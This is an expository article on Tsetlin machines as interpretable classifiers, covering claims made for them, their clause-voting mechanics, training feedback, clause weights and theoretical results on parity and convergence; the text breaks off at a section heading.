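# Tsetlin machines as interpretable alternatives to neural networks

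## What a Tsetlin machine is and what is claimed for it

A Tsetlin machine is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases into classes. It learns rules of the form "if A and B and not C", which vote on each new case. In *The Tsetlin Machine* (2018), Ole-Christoffer Granmo presented the method as a simpler alternative to the neural network, which learns by adjusting large numbers of numerical weights. Much of the interest in it comes from wanting people to be able to read the reasons that actually produced a model's output, such as a refused loan or a tumour flagged as malignant.

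An engineer can inspect every number in a large neural network's calculation, but the calculation is usually too long and tangled for a person to follow. This matters legally as well as morally. Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, list credit approval, insurance underwriting, clinical risk assessment and hiring as areas where the European Union's AI Act and its data protection regulation require explainability.

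### Explaining a model afterwards, or reading it

One way to meet such a duty is post-hoc explanation, which keeps the opaque model and uses another method to explain its output. The explanation may be a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the result, a simpler model fitted to imitate the original, or a counterfactual, which is a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision ("with $1,000 less debt you would have qualified"). The alternative is a model that is interpretable by construction. A person can read such a model's decision procedure directly, so no separate explanation has to approximate it.

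The Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) made an influential case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She begins by arguing that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, making the original unnecessary, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a person whose loan or bail is at stake has no way to tell whether their case is among them.

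Matching a model's outputs is not enough to explain it either. Courts in the United States use a proprietary score called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the data, so an imitation can use race even if the original does not. COMPAS may still be unfair, but the imitation could not show what it computes. Heat maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin prints two for the same photograph, one giving the evidence that it shows a husky and the other the evidence that it shows a flute, and they look essentially alike.

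Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models are necessarily less accurate, calling it a myth. Her claim is limited to structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of prior arrests. She argues that on such data, deep networks and large ensembles of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. In a 2018 contest on predicting credit default, readable models performed as well as black boxes, although the organisers had told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but reading the models and repairing the data brought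 significant improvements.

COMPAS is weak evidence for this argument because, by Rudin's own account, experts designed it from surveys and no standard machine-learning algorithm produced it. Research she cites gives better support, since it found that standard machine-learning tools predicted reoffending about as well as readable ones. Her remark that she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box is based on her experience as a practitioner, not on a survey. She also grants that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, where the raw features are pixels, although she expects readable network designs to keep most of those advantages.

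Rudin offers a general reason to expect accurate readable models. A finite dataset usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and the larger that set of models is, the more likely it is to contain a readable one, though finding it can be computationally hard. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. Such a rule would make it important to know which interpretable models exist and how good they are, and the Tsetlin machine is one candidate.

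### Three symptoms and three clauses

In an invented example, a machine predicts whether a patient has influenza from three yes/no facts: fever, cough and rash. Each fact is a *feature*. A *literal* is a feature or its negation, so three features give six literals ("cough", "not cough" and so on). For a patient with a fever, no cough and no rash, the true literals are "fever", "not cough" and "not rash". A *clause* joins some of the literals with AND, and it *fires* when all of them are true. Each clause counts either for or against the diagnosis.

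| Clause | Counts | Fires for this patient? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever AND cough | for influenza | no, there is no cough | 0 |
| fever AND NOT rash | for influenza | yes | +1 |
| rash AND NOT cough | against influenza | no, there is no rash | 0 |

The *vote sum* is the number of firing clauses for the class minus the number of firing clauses against it:

vote sum = (firing clauses for) − (firing clauses against) = 1 − 0 = +1

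In Granmo's original design, the machine outputs "yes" when this sum is zero or more, so here it outputs influenza. In later versions, clauses can have weights, and a clause that fires adds or subtracts its weight instead of 1. With more than two classes, each class has its own vote sum, and the machine outputs the class with the highest sum.

The reason for the output is in plain view: the patient has a fever and no rash, and no clause counted against. It is also easy to see what would have changed the result. Give the same patient a rash and the second clause falls silent while the third fires, for a vote sum of −1. Give them a cough instead and both clauses in favour fire, for +2. (These are reasons for the machine's output. They say nothing about what causes influenza, and they would make poor medicine.)

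The size of the vote sum also serves as a measure of confidence. In *Confidence, Trustworthiness, and Composites*, a chapter of his textbook, Granmo (2023) uses three rules to predict whether each of six students will pass a course. Five of the students get a vote sum of at least 1 in one direction or the other, and the machine classifies all five correctly. The sixth finished the textbook but skipped the lectures and assignments, which gives one vote each way and a sum of zero, and the machine gets that student wrong. Granmo cautions that a confident machine can still perform badly, so someone has to check on labelled cases that accuracy rises with the vote sum. In his example of a machine that sorts colour photographs into 100 classes, accuracy rises from about 34% over all the images to 100% among those with the highest vote sums.

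Few real records consist of yes/no facts, so measurements, pixels or words must first be converted into true/false features, a step called *Booleanisation*. *torchtsetlin* (Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo, 2026), a software library for Tsetlin machines, gives typical methods. A tumour measurement becomes a set of threshold questions, such as whether the worst perimeter is at least 105.9. A pixel in a scanned digit counts as true if its brightness is above 75. A film review becomes a list of which of 5,000 selected words and word pairs it contains.

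A clause can use only the thresholds that Booleanisation has supplied, so part of the modelling is done before learning starts. Booleanisation also determines what the clauses are about. A doctor can dispute a statement about a tumour's perimeter, but there is little to dispute in a statement that one particular pixel is dark, however short the clause.

### Where it came from, and how it differs from trees and rule lists

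The name honours Mikhail Tsetlin, a Soviet mathematician who in 1961 described a simple learning device now called the Tsetlin automaton. Its only memory is an integer counter. Rewards and penalties move the counter up or down, and its value determines which of two actions the automaton takes, so the automaton learns which action is rewarded more often. Researchers used such automata for decades on problems like routing and resource allocation, but large teams of them worked badly because each automaton's trial and error added noise to the feedback the others received.

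Granmo, of the University of Agder in Norway, devised a scheme of rewards and penalties meant to let thousands of automata work together. Each automaton's value determines whether one particular clause includes one particular literal. Training does not use gradients, the slopes that neural-network training follows. According to *About the author*, a page on his textbook's website, in 2022 the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Consortium gave Granmo its award for the AI research paper of the decade.

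Rule-based classifiers are much older than the Tsetlin machine, and some are easier to read. In a decision tree, each case follows a single path of questions from the top to a final answer. Every path begins with the same question, and standard algorithms grow the tree greedily, choosing one split at a time. A Tsetlin machine evaluates all its clauses on every case, with no shared first question, and any number of them may match, including clauses that support conflicting answers.

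In an ordered rule list, the first rule that matches a case determines the prediction. The three-rule model that Rudin compares with COMPAS predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three priors, and otherwise predicts no arrest. A reader has to keep the earlier rules in mind to know whom a later one covers. Clauses in a Tsetlin machine have no order, so a reader can interpret each one separately, but the outcome also depends on the votes of the other clauses.

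This follows from a choice in Granmo's 2018 design. He began with clauses joined by OR, so that the output is "yes" as soon as any clause fires. With enough clauses, this can express any logical formula over the features. He then replaced the OR with the vote count to cope with noisy data. The change affects what counts as a reason. Rudin describes a lender whose model refuses a loan if any one of a set of AND-rules is true, for example "at least one recent delinquency AND high percentage of delinquent trades". Even if there are hundreds of rules, the lender needs to show the applicant only one, because that one is enough for the refusal. With voting, other clauses can outweigh any single clause, so a faithful explanation of a refusal has to include the whole tally.

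Size is another difference. CORELS, the algorithm behind Rudin's rule list, minimises the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error on the training data by at least one percentage point to be included. The basic Tsetlin machine has no such penalty on the number of clauses. The user sets that number beforehand, often in the hundreds or thousands.

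### What the developers claim

The 2018 paper claimed "easy-to-interpret" formulas, an inherent computational advantage, and accuracy competitive with that of several standard methods, including multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network. The Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAIR) at Agder, which Granmo founded, makes stronger claims. Its web page, *Tsetlin Machine*, describes both the learned model and the learning process as easy to follow, and claims competitive accuracy across a range of tasks, ultra-low energy use and unrivalled speed.

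More recent papers word the accuracy claim carefully. *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* (Granmo, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2026) claims "accuracy comparable to deep learning on an increasing number of datasets", which implies that the accuracy is not comparable on others. Thambawita and colleagues (November 2026) call the models "interpretable by construction and cheap to evaluate". They grant that deep networks deliver the accuracy in applications such as medical imaging, and present the Tsetlin machine as a different trade-off.

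The boldest claims come from Literal Labs, a company that sells a platform for training Tsetlin machines and whose technical steering committee Granmo chairs. It advertises decisions 54 times faster than a neural network's, using 1/52 of the energy, with accuracy within 2% of "comparable" networks. The significance of these figures depends heavily on which networks the company counts as comparable.

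Claims about readability, accuracy and resource use need different kinds of evidence, and readability involves two claims. The first, that the clauses are what the model actually computes, is true by definition. The second, that people can understand and use the clauses, can only be tested with readers. Rudin cites an old finding that a person can handle about seven items at once, but the benchmark settings that Thambawita and colleagues adopted from earlier libraries use 800 clauses per class for breast-cancer records and 2,000 per class for handwritten digits.

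Benchmarks can test the accuracy claim, but how much a good result means depends on the data. If Rudin is right that most algorithms perform about equally on structured records, then logistic regression can also match a neural network there, and the more important comparison is between Tsetlin machines and short rule lists or simple scoring systems. Matching a strong network on images or free text would be much more impressive. Scores also depend on which training round is reported. In the comparison by Thambawita and colleagues, one older library reached about 88% on film reviews during training but averaged 81% after the final round, so reporting the best round would overstate its accuracy by nearly seven points.

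The claim that Tsetlin machines use fewer computing resources than neural networks seems plausible, because evaluating clauses takes only elementary logic and counting, while neural networks rely on many multiplications. A fair test compares a Tsetlin machine with a neural network of about the same accuracy on the same hardware, and measures the time, energy and memory used in training separately from those used for each decision.

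In his first paper, Granmo also argued that the machine finds a formula of optimal accuracy with probability arbitrarily close to one, and that it has no inferior local optima to get stuck in. He supported this with two theorems and a sketch of a convergence proof. Benchmarks can't settle whether the claim is true. It has to be settled mathematically, and the answer depends on exactly how the rewards and penalties work.

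## How a Tsetlin machine learns its clauses

A Tsetlin machine trains on one labelled example at a time. For each example, it evaluates every clause, compares the vote sum with a target, picks some clauses at random, and moves the counters for their literals up or down by one. It usually goes through the whole training set many times.

### A counter for every literal in every clause

Each clause has one Tsetlin automaton for each literal it could contain. The automaton's counter has states numbered 1 to 2N, where the user chooses N. The clause excludes the literal in states 1 to N and includes it in states N + 1 to 2N. Granmo's 2018 algorithm starts each counter at random in state N or N + 1, where a single step can reverse the decision. A counter at 2N has to take N steps down before the clause excludes its literal, so a larger N makes a settled clause harder to change.

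Papers on Tsetlin machines describe these steps as rewards and penalties. A reward moves the counter away from the boundary, strengthening its current decision, while a penalty moves it towards the boundary and eventually across. A reward for including a literal and a penalty for excluding it therefore both raise the counter. It is simpler to track only whether a counter goes up, towards inclusion, or down, towards exclusion.

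The number of automata grows quickly. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit gives 784 features and 1,568 literals. With 2,000 clauses for each of the ten digits, the machine has more than 31 million automata. They do not communicate with each other, and only the feedback coordinates them.

In the original design, half of each class's clauses are *positive* (they count for the class) and half are *negative* (they count against it). A clause keeps its polarity throughout training.

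### Which clauses receive feedback

The user sets a voting margin, T. Training aims for a vote sum of T on examples that belong to the class and −T on examples that do not. The machine calculates the vote sum v, clips it to the range from −T to T, and then gives each of the class's clauses feedback with this probability:

- (T − v)/2T if the example belongs to the class
- (T + v)/2T if it does not

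With T = 4 and an example of the class, the probability of feedback is 1 when v is −4, 0.5 when v is 0, 0.25 when v is 2, and 0 when v is 4 or more. A vote sum of 2 gives the right answer, but clauses can still receive feedback because the sum is below T. The machine makes a separate random draw for each clause, so the same example can trigger feedback to one of two identical clauses and not the other.

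A Tsetlin machine learns its clauses through two types of feedback. Type I makes a clause more likely to fire on examples like the current one, and Type II makes it stop firing on them. Positive clauses get Type I feedback from examples of the class and Type II from other examples. Negative clauses get the reverse, since they are supposed to fire on examples outside the class.

With more than two classes, each example trains the clauses of its own class and those of one other class chosen at random. It serves as a counterexample for that other class. An image of a 7 might train the clauses for 7 and for 2, leaving the other eight digits' clauses unchanged.

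### Type I and Type II feedback

Once a clause has been picked, what happens to each counter depends on whether the clause fires on the example and whether the counter's literal is true. Seraj, Sharma and Granmo (2022), in *Tsetlin Machine for Solving Contextual Bandit Problems*, give a compact statement of the rules, splitting Type I into Ia and Ib:

| | Clause fires, literal true | Clause fires, literal false | Clause does not fire |
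|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | up with probability (s − 1)/s (Ia) | down with probability 1/s (Ib) | down with probability 1/s (Ib) |
| Type II | no change | up, always | no change |

The user also sets the specificity, s. When s is 10, Type Ia raises a counter nine times out of ten and Type Ib lowers one once in ten, so clauses gain literals much faster than they lose them.

Type Ia makes a matching clause more specific by adding literals that are true of the example. Type Ib removes literals, which keeps clauses from memorising single examples. If a clause fails to fire on an example it should match, Type Ib lowers the counters of all its literals, true or false, and over many examples the clause loses literals until it matches an example again.

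Type II corrects false alarms. One false literal is enough to silence a clause, so Type II raises the counters of all the literals that are false in the example until one of them enters the clause. (The clause can't already contain any of them, or it would not have fired.)

A literal that enters this way starts at state N + 1, the shallowest on the "include" side. Type I feedback then determines whether it stays, as Phoulady, Granmo and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Weighted Tsetlin Machine*. If the longer clause still matches a common pattern in the class, the literal's counter rises. Otherwise the counter falls and the literal drops out.

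Many implementations offer a variant called boosting, in which Type Ia feedback raises counters with probability 1 instead of (s − 1)/s. Granmo derived the original probabilities mathematically but found that boosting improved accuracy on some real datasets. His textbook chapter calls Type Ia, Ib and II feedback Recognize, Erase and Reject.

### One clause and two examples

Suppose there are two features, x1 and x2, with s = 4 and T = 4, and consider a positive clause that contains only x1. To keep the numbers small, let N = 4, so each counter runs from 1 to 8 and includes its literal at 5 or above.

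The first training example belongs to the class and has x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The clause fires, and the vote sum from all the clauses is 2. The clause receives Type I feedback with probability (4 − 2)/8 = 0.25. If it does, the counters for the true literals, x1 and NOT x2, each go up with probability 0.75, and the counters for the false literals, NOT x1 and x2, each go down with probability 0.25.

The next example, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, does not belong to the class, but the clause still fires because it checks only x1. If the vote sum is again 2, the probability of feedback is (4 + 2)/8 = 0.75, three times as high as before, because 2 is far from the target of −4. This time the feedback is Type II, which raises the counters of both false literals, NOT x1 and NOT x2, with probability 1.

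If the clause receives feedback both times, its counters might move like this:

| Literal | Start | After x1 = 1, x2 = 0 (in the class) | After x1 = 1, x2 = 1 (outside it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 7, included | 8, included | 8, included |
| NOT x1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NOT x2 | 3 | 4 | 5, included |

The clause is now "x1 AND NOT x2". It still fires on the first example but no longer fires on the second. If NOT x2 had started in a lower state, the change would have taken more rounds of feedback, and the clause would have kept firing wrongly until then.

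Type II feedback pushes both NOT x1 and NOT x2 toward inclusion because it depends only on which literals are false in the example, not on whether the clause already contains the opposite literal. On examples of the class where x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, Type I feedback tends to raise NOT x2 and lower NOT x1, so NOT x2 usually reaches the boundary first.

Sometimes NOT x1 does enter a clause that already contains x1. The clause then becomes "x1 AND NOT x1", which no input can satisfy, so it casts no votes and Type II feedback no longer affects it. Type Ib feedback can still repair it, because every round of Type I feedback is now Type Ib and lowers each of the clause's counters with probability 0.25. NOT x1 has only just entered, so a single step down removes it, whereas x1 probably needs more steps.

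Without this clause's vote, the vote sum on the first example is 1, so the probability of feedback is (4 − 1)/8 = 0.375. Each time the example comes up, the chance of removing NOT x1 is 0.375 × 0.25, or about 9%. If the other clauses stay the same, the removal takes about eleven showings of the example on average. If training stops before then, the machine keeps a clause that can never vote. Such a clause doesn't reduce accuracy, but it makes the model harder to read.

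### What s controls

A short calculation shows how s determines the length of clauses. Consider Type I feedback alone, and let p be the share of the class's examples on which the clause fires and a given literal is true. When the clause receives feedback, the literal's counter goes up with probability p(s − 1)/s and down with probability (1 − p)/s. The difference is

p(s − 1)/s − (1 − p)/s = p − 1/s

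The counter therefore tends to rise if p is greater than 1/s and to fall if p is smaller. With s = 4, a clause tends to add a literal only if the clause would still match more than a quarter of the class's examples. A higher s lets clauses describe rarer patterns, which require more literals.

We can check this on an artificial problem from Granmo's 2018 experiments. Each example has twelve yes/no features. The class depends on whether exactly one of two particular features is true (XOR), and the other ten are random. Granmo also reversed 40% of the labels. A correct clause such as "x1 AND NOT x2" then matches about 30% of the examples labelled as belonging to the class. With an irrelevant feature added, it would match about 15%. By the calculation above, s should be between about 3.3 and 6.7, high enough to keep the two useful literals and low enough to exclude the irrelevant ones.

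Granmo ran the experiment 100 times for each of a range of values of s. Accuracy rose with s up to a point and then gradually declined, and he chose 3.9. With that value and 20 clauses, the machine averaged 99.3% accuracy on test examples with correct labels. The calculation is only a guide, however, because it ignores Type II feedback and the changing vote sums.

A literal can be frequent enough to stay in a clause without being informative. In *An Introduction to Tsetlin Machines*, Granmo (2022) considers a literal that is true in 10% of the examples both inside and outside a class, and so doesn't help to identify the class. With a four-state automaton, the rule includes this literal 4% of the time when s = 1 and 87% of the time when s = 15. A reader therefore can't assume that every literal in a clause helps to tell the classes apart, especially if s is high.

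In the basic machine, all clauses share the same s. Granmo needed s = 40 and 10,000 clauses to predict the best moves in a small part of the board game Axis & Allies. He suggested that sharing one s might be one reason the machine needed so many clauses, since it had to learn even simple patterns in fine detail.

### Why T spreads clauses over different patterns

If every clause received the same feedback from every example, many of them would converge on the same common pattern and leave rarer ones uncovered. The voting margin prevents this by stopping feedback from examples of a pattern once the clauses matching it produce a vote sum of T. Feedback then comes only from examples whose vote sums are still short of the target, and clauses that match nothing useful gradually come to match those examples.

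Granmo's textbook chapter demonstrates the effect with two rules learning "x1 or x2" from data in which 10% of the outputs are wrong. One rule should be "x1" and the other "x2". Without a voting margin, both rules most often end up as "x1 AND x2", which misses every case where only one of the features is true. Granmo then adds a margin of 2, so that an example of the class gives no feedback when both rules vote for it and gives feedback half the time when only one does. With this margin, one rule almost always becomes "x1" and the other "x2", and the probability that both become "x1 AND x2" rounds to zero.

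T also determines how many clauses learn each pattern. With T = 50, training keeps adding clauses for a pattern until their votes exceed the opposing votes by 50. This redundancy protects against noise, since a few badly formed clauses can't change the result, but it makes the model longer. If T is too large for the number of clauses, the machine can run out of clauses before it has covered the rarer patterns.

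*Extending the Tsetlin Machine with Integer-Weighted Clauses for Increased Interpretability* (Abeyrathna, Granmo and Goodwin, 2020) lists all ten clauses of a machine that predicts bankruptcy from company ratings. The five clauses on one side are identical. Each tests whether the company's competitiveness is negative and not average, and the second condition is redundant.

### Clause weights

A Tsetlin machine can avoid such repetition by keeping a single copy of the clause and giving it a larger vote. Phoulady and colleagues introduced this method in 2019. Every clause starts with a weight of 1. Training multiplies a firing clause's weight by 1 + γ when the clause receives Type I feedback and divides it by 1 + γ when the clause receives Type II feedback, where γ is a learning rate that the user sets. The weights of clauses that do not fire stay the same.

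Their weighted machine matched the plain one's accuracy with far fewer clauses. It used 500 per class instead of 2,000 on the MNIST handwritten digits, 3,200 instead of 10,000 on IMDb film reviews, and 200 instead of 10,000 to predict the winner from Connect-4 positions. The IMDb comparison uses peak accuracy, the best test score over all training rounds. With equal numbers of clauses, weights raised accuracy slightly on MNIST and IMDb, and from 82.5% to 87.3% on Connect-4.

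Fractional weights make the tally harder to read. In a machine trained on digits, the weights ranged from 0.09 to 21.01, so the heaviest clause counted about 233 times as much as the lightest. Abeyrathna and colleagues (2020) use whole numbers instead. A firing clause's weight rises by 1 when the clause receives Type I feedback and falls by 1 when it receives Type II, with no learning rate to tune. A weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies of the clause, and a weight of 0 switches the clause off.

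Across five small datasets, the best integer-weighted machines contained on average 6.5 times fewer literals than the best plain machines and 120 times fewer than the best machines with fractional weights. The second figure is much larger because of one dataset, on predicting which way a balance scale tips, where the best fractional-weight machine had 66,310 literals and the best integer-weighted one had 120. The shorter models were sometimes less accurate. On breast-cancer recurrence, the integer-weighted machine had two literals and was right 60% of the time, compared with 70% for a plain machine with 21 literals.

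Clause weights remain a standard option. The *torchtsetlin* library by Thambawita and colleagues increases a clause's weight by the number of Type I events the clause receives while firing and decreases it by the number of Type II events. It keeps every weight at 1 or above, so it never switches a clause off completely. Weights also make vote sums much larger, which changes the sensible voting margin.

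### Clauses shared between classes

In the original design, each class has its own clauses. If a vertical stroke helps identify a 1, a 4 and a 9, the machine has to learn it three times. In *Coalesced Multi-Output Tsetlin Machines with Clause Sharing*, Glimsdal and Granmo (2021) put all the clauses into one pool and gave each clause a separate whole-number weight for every class. When a clause fires, it adds its weight for each class to that class's vote sum. The same clause might add 3 for the digit 1, add 2 for the digit 4 and subtract 5 for the digit 0.

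The sign of the weight replaces the fixed polarity. A clause counts as positive for a class if its weight for that class is positive, and as negative if the weight is negative. Training adjusts the weights and the literals together.

Sharing helps most when there are few clauses. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories, sharing raised accuracy from 71.99% to 89.66% with 50 clauses per class. With more than 1,000 clauses per class, the two designs had similar accuracy, presumably because each class had enough clauses of its own. Sharing shortens the list of clauses, but each clause has a row of weights, and a reader can no longer treat it as a statement about one class.

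### Predicting numbers

Abeyrathna, Granmo and colleagues (2019), in *The Regression Tsetlin Machine*, adapted the method to predict a quantity instead of a class. They removed the negative clauses and turned the number of firing clauses into a prediction:

prediction = (number of firing clauses ÷ T) × largest value in the training data

Clauses receive Type I feedback when the prediction is too low, so that more of them fire, and Type II feedback when it is too high. The probability of feedback is proportional to the size of the error, which keeps the prediction from swinging back and forth once it is nearly right.

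The simplest test has two yes/no inputs, x1 and x2. x1 is worth 200 and x2 is worth 100, so the largest value is 300. With T = 3, each firing clause adds 100, so two copies of the clause "x1" and one of "x2" solve the problem exactly. If only x1 is true, two clauses fire and the prediction is 200, and if both inputs are true, all three fire and the prediction is 300.

However, every extra unit of output takes another clause. The same kind of problem takes seven clauses with three inputs and fifteen with four. *A Regression Tsetlin Machine with Integer Weighted Clauses for Compact Pattern Representation* (2020) replaces repeated clauses with one weighted clause. Four clauses with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 can then replace fifteen unweighted ones. In tests on six artificial datasets, the weighted version was at least as accurate as the unweighted one while using much less computation.

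Other variants change what a clause can match, for example a patch anywhere in an image or part of a graph, but they use the same two types of feedback.

### How this differs from gradient descent

Gradient descent trains a neural network to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are. It calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. This requires the loss to vary smoothly with the weights, but a clause changes in discrete steps because each literal is either in it or out of it.

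Each counter in a Tsetlin machine moves by one whole step or stays put. Most steps leave the clause unchanged because the counter remains on the same side of the boundary. The counters are used only during training, and the finished model needs only the list of included literals and any clause weights.

A major advantage of gradient descent is that it can use the chain rule to calculate how much each weight in an early layer contributed to the final error. The feedback rules above, by contrast, apply to a single layer of clauses whose votes count directly toward the result. Granmo sketched multi-layer and recurrent versions in 2018, but left open how best to train them.

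Training a Tsetlin machine involves more randomness than training a neural network. Neural networks usually start from random weights and see their examples in random order, but the basic update for a given batch of examples is fixed. A Tsetlin machine also randomly chooses which clauses receive feedback, which of their counters Type I feedback moves, and which other class to train on each example. As a result, its clauses never completely settle. Granmo's textbook chapter describes the outcome of training as a probability distribution over sets of rules, with the machine moving among these sets for as long as it trains. If two rules are equally good, it will alternate between them. A person reads the clauses that were in place when training stopped, and another run might have produced different clauses with the same accuracy.

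The user has to choose the number of clauses, T, s, N and the number of training rounds, as well as the Booleanisation. Settings that work for one problem can be far off for another, as these examples from the benchmarks of Thambawita and colleagues show:

| Task | Clauses per class | T | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with noisy labels | 10 | 15 | 3.9 |
| Breast-cancer records | 800 | 40 | 5 |
| Handwritten digits | 2,000 | 50 | 10 |
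| Handwritten digits, weighted clauses | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Film reviews, weighted clauses | 10,000 | 8,000 | 10 |

No formula gives the right number of clauses. Granmo recommends trying several values, as one would for the number of units in a neural network layer. The choice also affects how reliably training succeeds. On the bankruptcy records, two clauses are enough for a nearly perfect rule, and most of the runs by Abeyrathna and colleagues found one, but the failed runs lowered the average accuracy over 50 runs to 81%. With 10 clauses the average was 94%, and with 100 it was 99.8%, but the model had grown from 19 literals to 222. The alternative is to keep the machine small, train it several times and select the best run using held-out data.

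## What has been proved about clauses and their training

A Tsetlin machine can fail to learn a rule because it has too few clauses to express the rule, or because training doesn't find the right ones. Computer scientists have studied the first problem for decades, because ORs of AND-clauses are basic to logic and circuit design. The main theorems about training date from 2020 onwards, and Granmo co-authored all of them.

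### How many clauses a rule needs

An OR of AND-clauses can express any yes/no function of yes/no features. The construction uses one clause for each input whose answer is "yes". Each clause includes every feature, negated where that input has a 0, so it fires on that input alone. The OR of these clauses is therefore true for exactly the "yes" inputs. With n features there are 2^n possible inputs, so this construction needs at most 2^n clauses. Most useful rules need far fewer, because a clause that leaves out some features covers many inputs.

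Parity is the standard example of a function whose clauses can't leave anything out. The parity of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so for two bits it is XOR. Three bits need four clauses:

- x1 AND NOT x2 AND NOT x3
- NOT x1 AND x2 AND NOT x3
- NOT x1 AND NOT x2 AND x3
- x1 AND x2 AND x3

A clause that fires only on inputs with an odd number of 1s must test every bit, because flipping an omitted bit changes the parity but not the clause's output. For example, "x1 AND NOT x2" fires on both 100 and 101, although 101 has an even number of 1s. Each clause therefore covers a single input, and covering all the odd n-bit inputs takes at least 2^(n−1) clauses, or 524,288 for 20 bits. *Separating Circuits* (2021) gives 2^(n−1) as the exact minimum, and *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) has a computer-checked proof of the part about clause length.

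Parity takes fewer clauses if some mistakes are allowed. *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020) describes a method that splits the bits into two halves and outputs "odd" if either half has odd parity. This is wrong only when both halves are odd, which happens for a quarter of all inputs. For n bits the method takes 2^(n/2) clauses, or 1,024 for 20 bits, so the number still grows exponentially. The same paper cites a theorem that being right on 99% of inputs takes at least 2^(n/16) clauses.

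### What voting changes

Replacing the OR with a vote can reduce the number of clauses needed. Suppose a patient counts as high-risk when at least 8 of 15 risk factors are present. An OR needs a separate clause for every set of eight factors, 6,435 in all. With voting, 30 clauses of one literal each are enough. For each factor, one clause votes for the high-risk class when the factor is present, and another, containing the factor's negation, votes against the class when the factor is absent.

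Voting helps less with parity. For two bits, the expression

1 − 2(x1 AND NOT x2) − 2(NOT x1 AND x2)

equals +1 if the parity is even and −1 if it is odd. Multiply ten such expressions together, one for each pair of bits, and the sign of the product gives the parity of 20 bits. Multiplied out, the product is a vote among about 59,000 weighted clauses, roughly a ninth of what an OR needs.

*Polynomials that Sign Represent Parity and Descartes' Rule of Signs* (Basu, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2018) proves that a vote of AND-clauses needs at least 1.5^n clauses to compute the parity of n bits, whatever the weights. That is more than 3,300 clauses for 20 bits and about 4 × 10^17 for 100. With weights, a weaker limit on clause length still holds: at least one clause must test all n bits. This follows from a 1960s result by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, which the paper proves in a new way.

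A neural network can compute parity with few hidden units because each unit can test whether the number of 1s in the input reaches a threshold. For n bits, n hidden units are enough. The first switches on if at least one bit is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on, and the network adds their outputs with alternating signs. With more layers, according to *Average-Case Lower Bounds and Satisfiability Algorithms for Small Threshold Circuits* (2018), the number of connections need be only slightly larger than n. Extra layers help less when the units compute only AND and OR. Nesting clauses inside one another, as the graph version of the Tsetlin machine does, can reduce the number of clauses needed, but for any fixed number of layers, Johan Håstad's lower bound for parity still grows faster than any power of n.

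Parity is a worst case, and credit decisions and diagnoses seldom depend on whether a count is odd or even. They are probably closer to the risk-factor example, which voting handles well.

### One feature, then XOR

The theorems about training all assume that examples arrive at random, that every input that can occur keeps recurring forever, and that the machine has only positive clauses. The machine's state at any moment is the position of all its counters. Its next state depends only on the current one and on chance, which makes training a Markov chain. A state that the chain can never leave is *absorbing*. Training "converges" if, with unlimited time, the chain ends with probability 1 in an absorbing state that computes the right function. This happens when every absorbing state computes the right function and the chain has some chance of reaching one from any state it is in.

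Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the IDENTITY- and NOT Operators* that a single clause with one feature, x, converges to "x" if the label always equals x. The counter for NOT x can only move down, because NOT x is false in every example of the class. Once NOT x has left the clause, the counter for x can only move up. The argument holds for counters of any size, and swapping the labels gives the corresponding result for NOT.

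Wrong labels make the guarantee conditional. Suppose x is 1 half the time, and the label is 1 in a share a of the examples with x = 1 and a share b of those with x = 0. As the number of counter states grows without limit, the clause can converge to "x" if

(a + b)/a < s < (a + b)/(1 − a)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, any s between about 1.2 and 11 works. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, always answering "yes" would be right 85% of the time. But with s = 5, the clause settles on either "x", which is right 55% of the time, or "NOT x", which is right 45% of the time. Zhang and colleagues propose adding a second clause so that each pattern has its own. So even with a single feature, the optimal accuracy that Granmo claimed in 2018 depends on s and the number of clauses.

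XOR has two patterns to learn, "x1 AND NOT x2" and "NOT x1 AND x2". Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the XOR Operator*, analysed a machine with two clauses and eight two-state counters, which has 256 possible states. Two of these are absorbing, meaning that the machine never leaves them, and in both, each clause has learned a different pattern. To check that there were no other absorbing states, they set s = 10 and T = 1, wrote out the probability of every move between states, and multiplied the resulting table by itself until its entries stopped changing. From every starting state, all the probability ended up in the two correct states. The calculation covers only one setting, but it shows that some Tsetlin machine learns XOR.

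For larger machines, Jiao and colleagues explain why the voting margin is necessary. If the training data contain only one of the two patterns, every clause converges to it. If they contain both and feedback never stops, no clause converges, because examples of each pattern disrupt the clauses that match the other. The margin prevents this disruption only when T clauses match each pattern, so convergence requires T to be at most half the number of clauses.

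### AND, OR and noisy data

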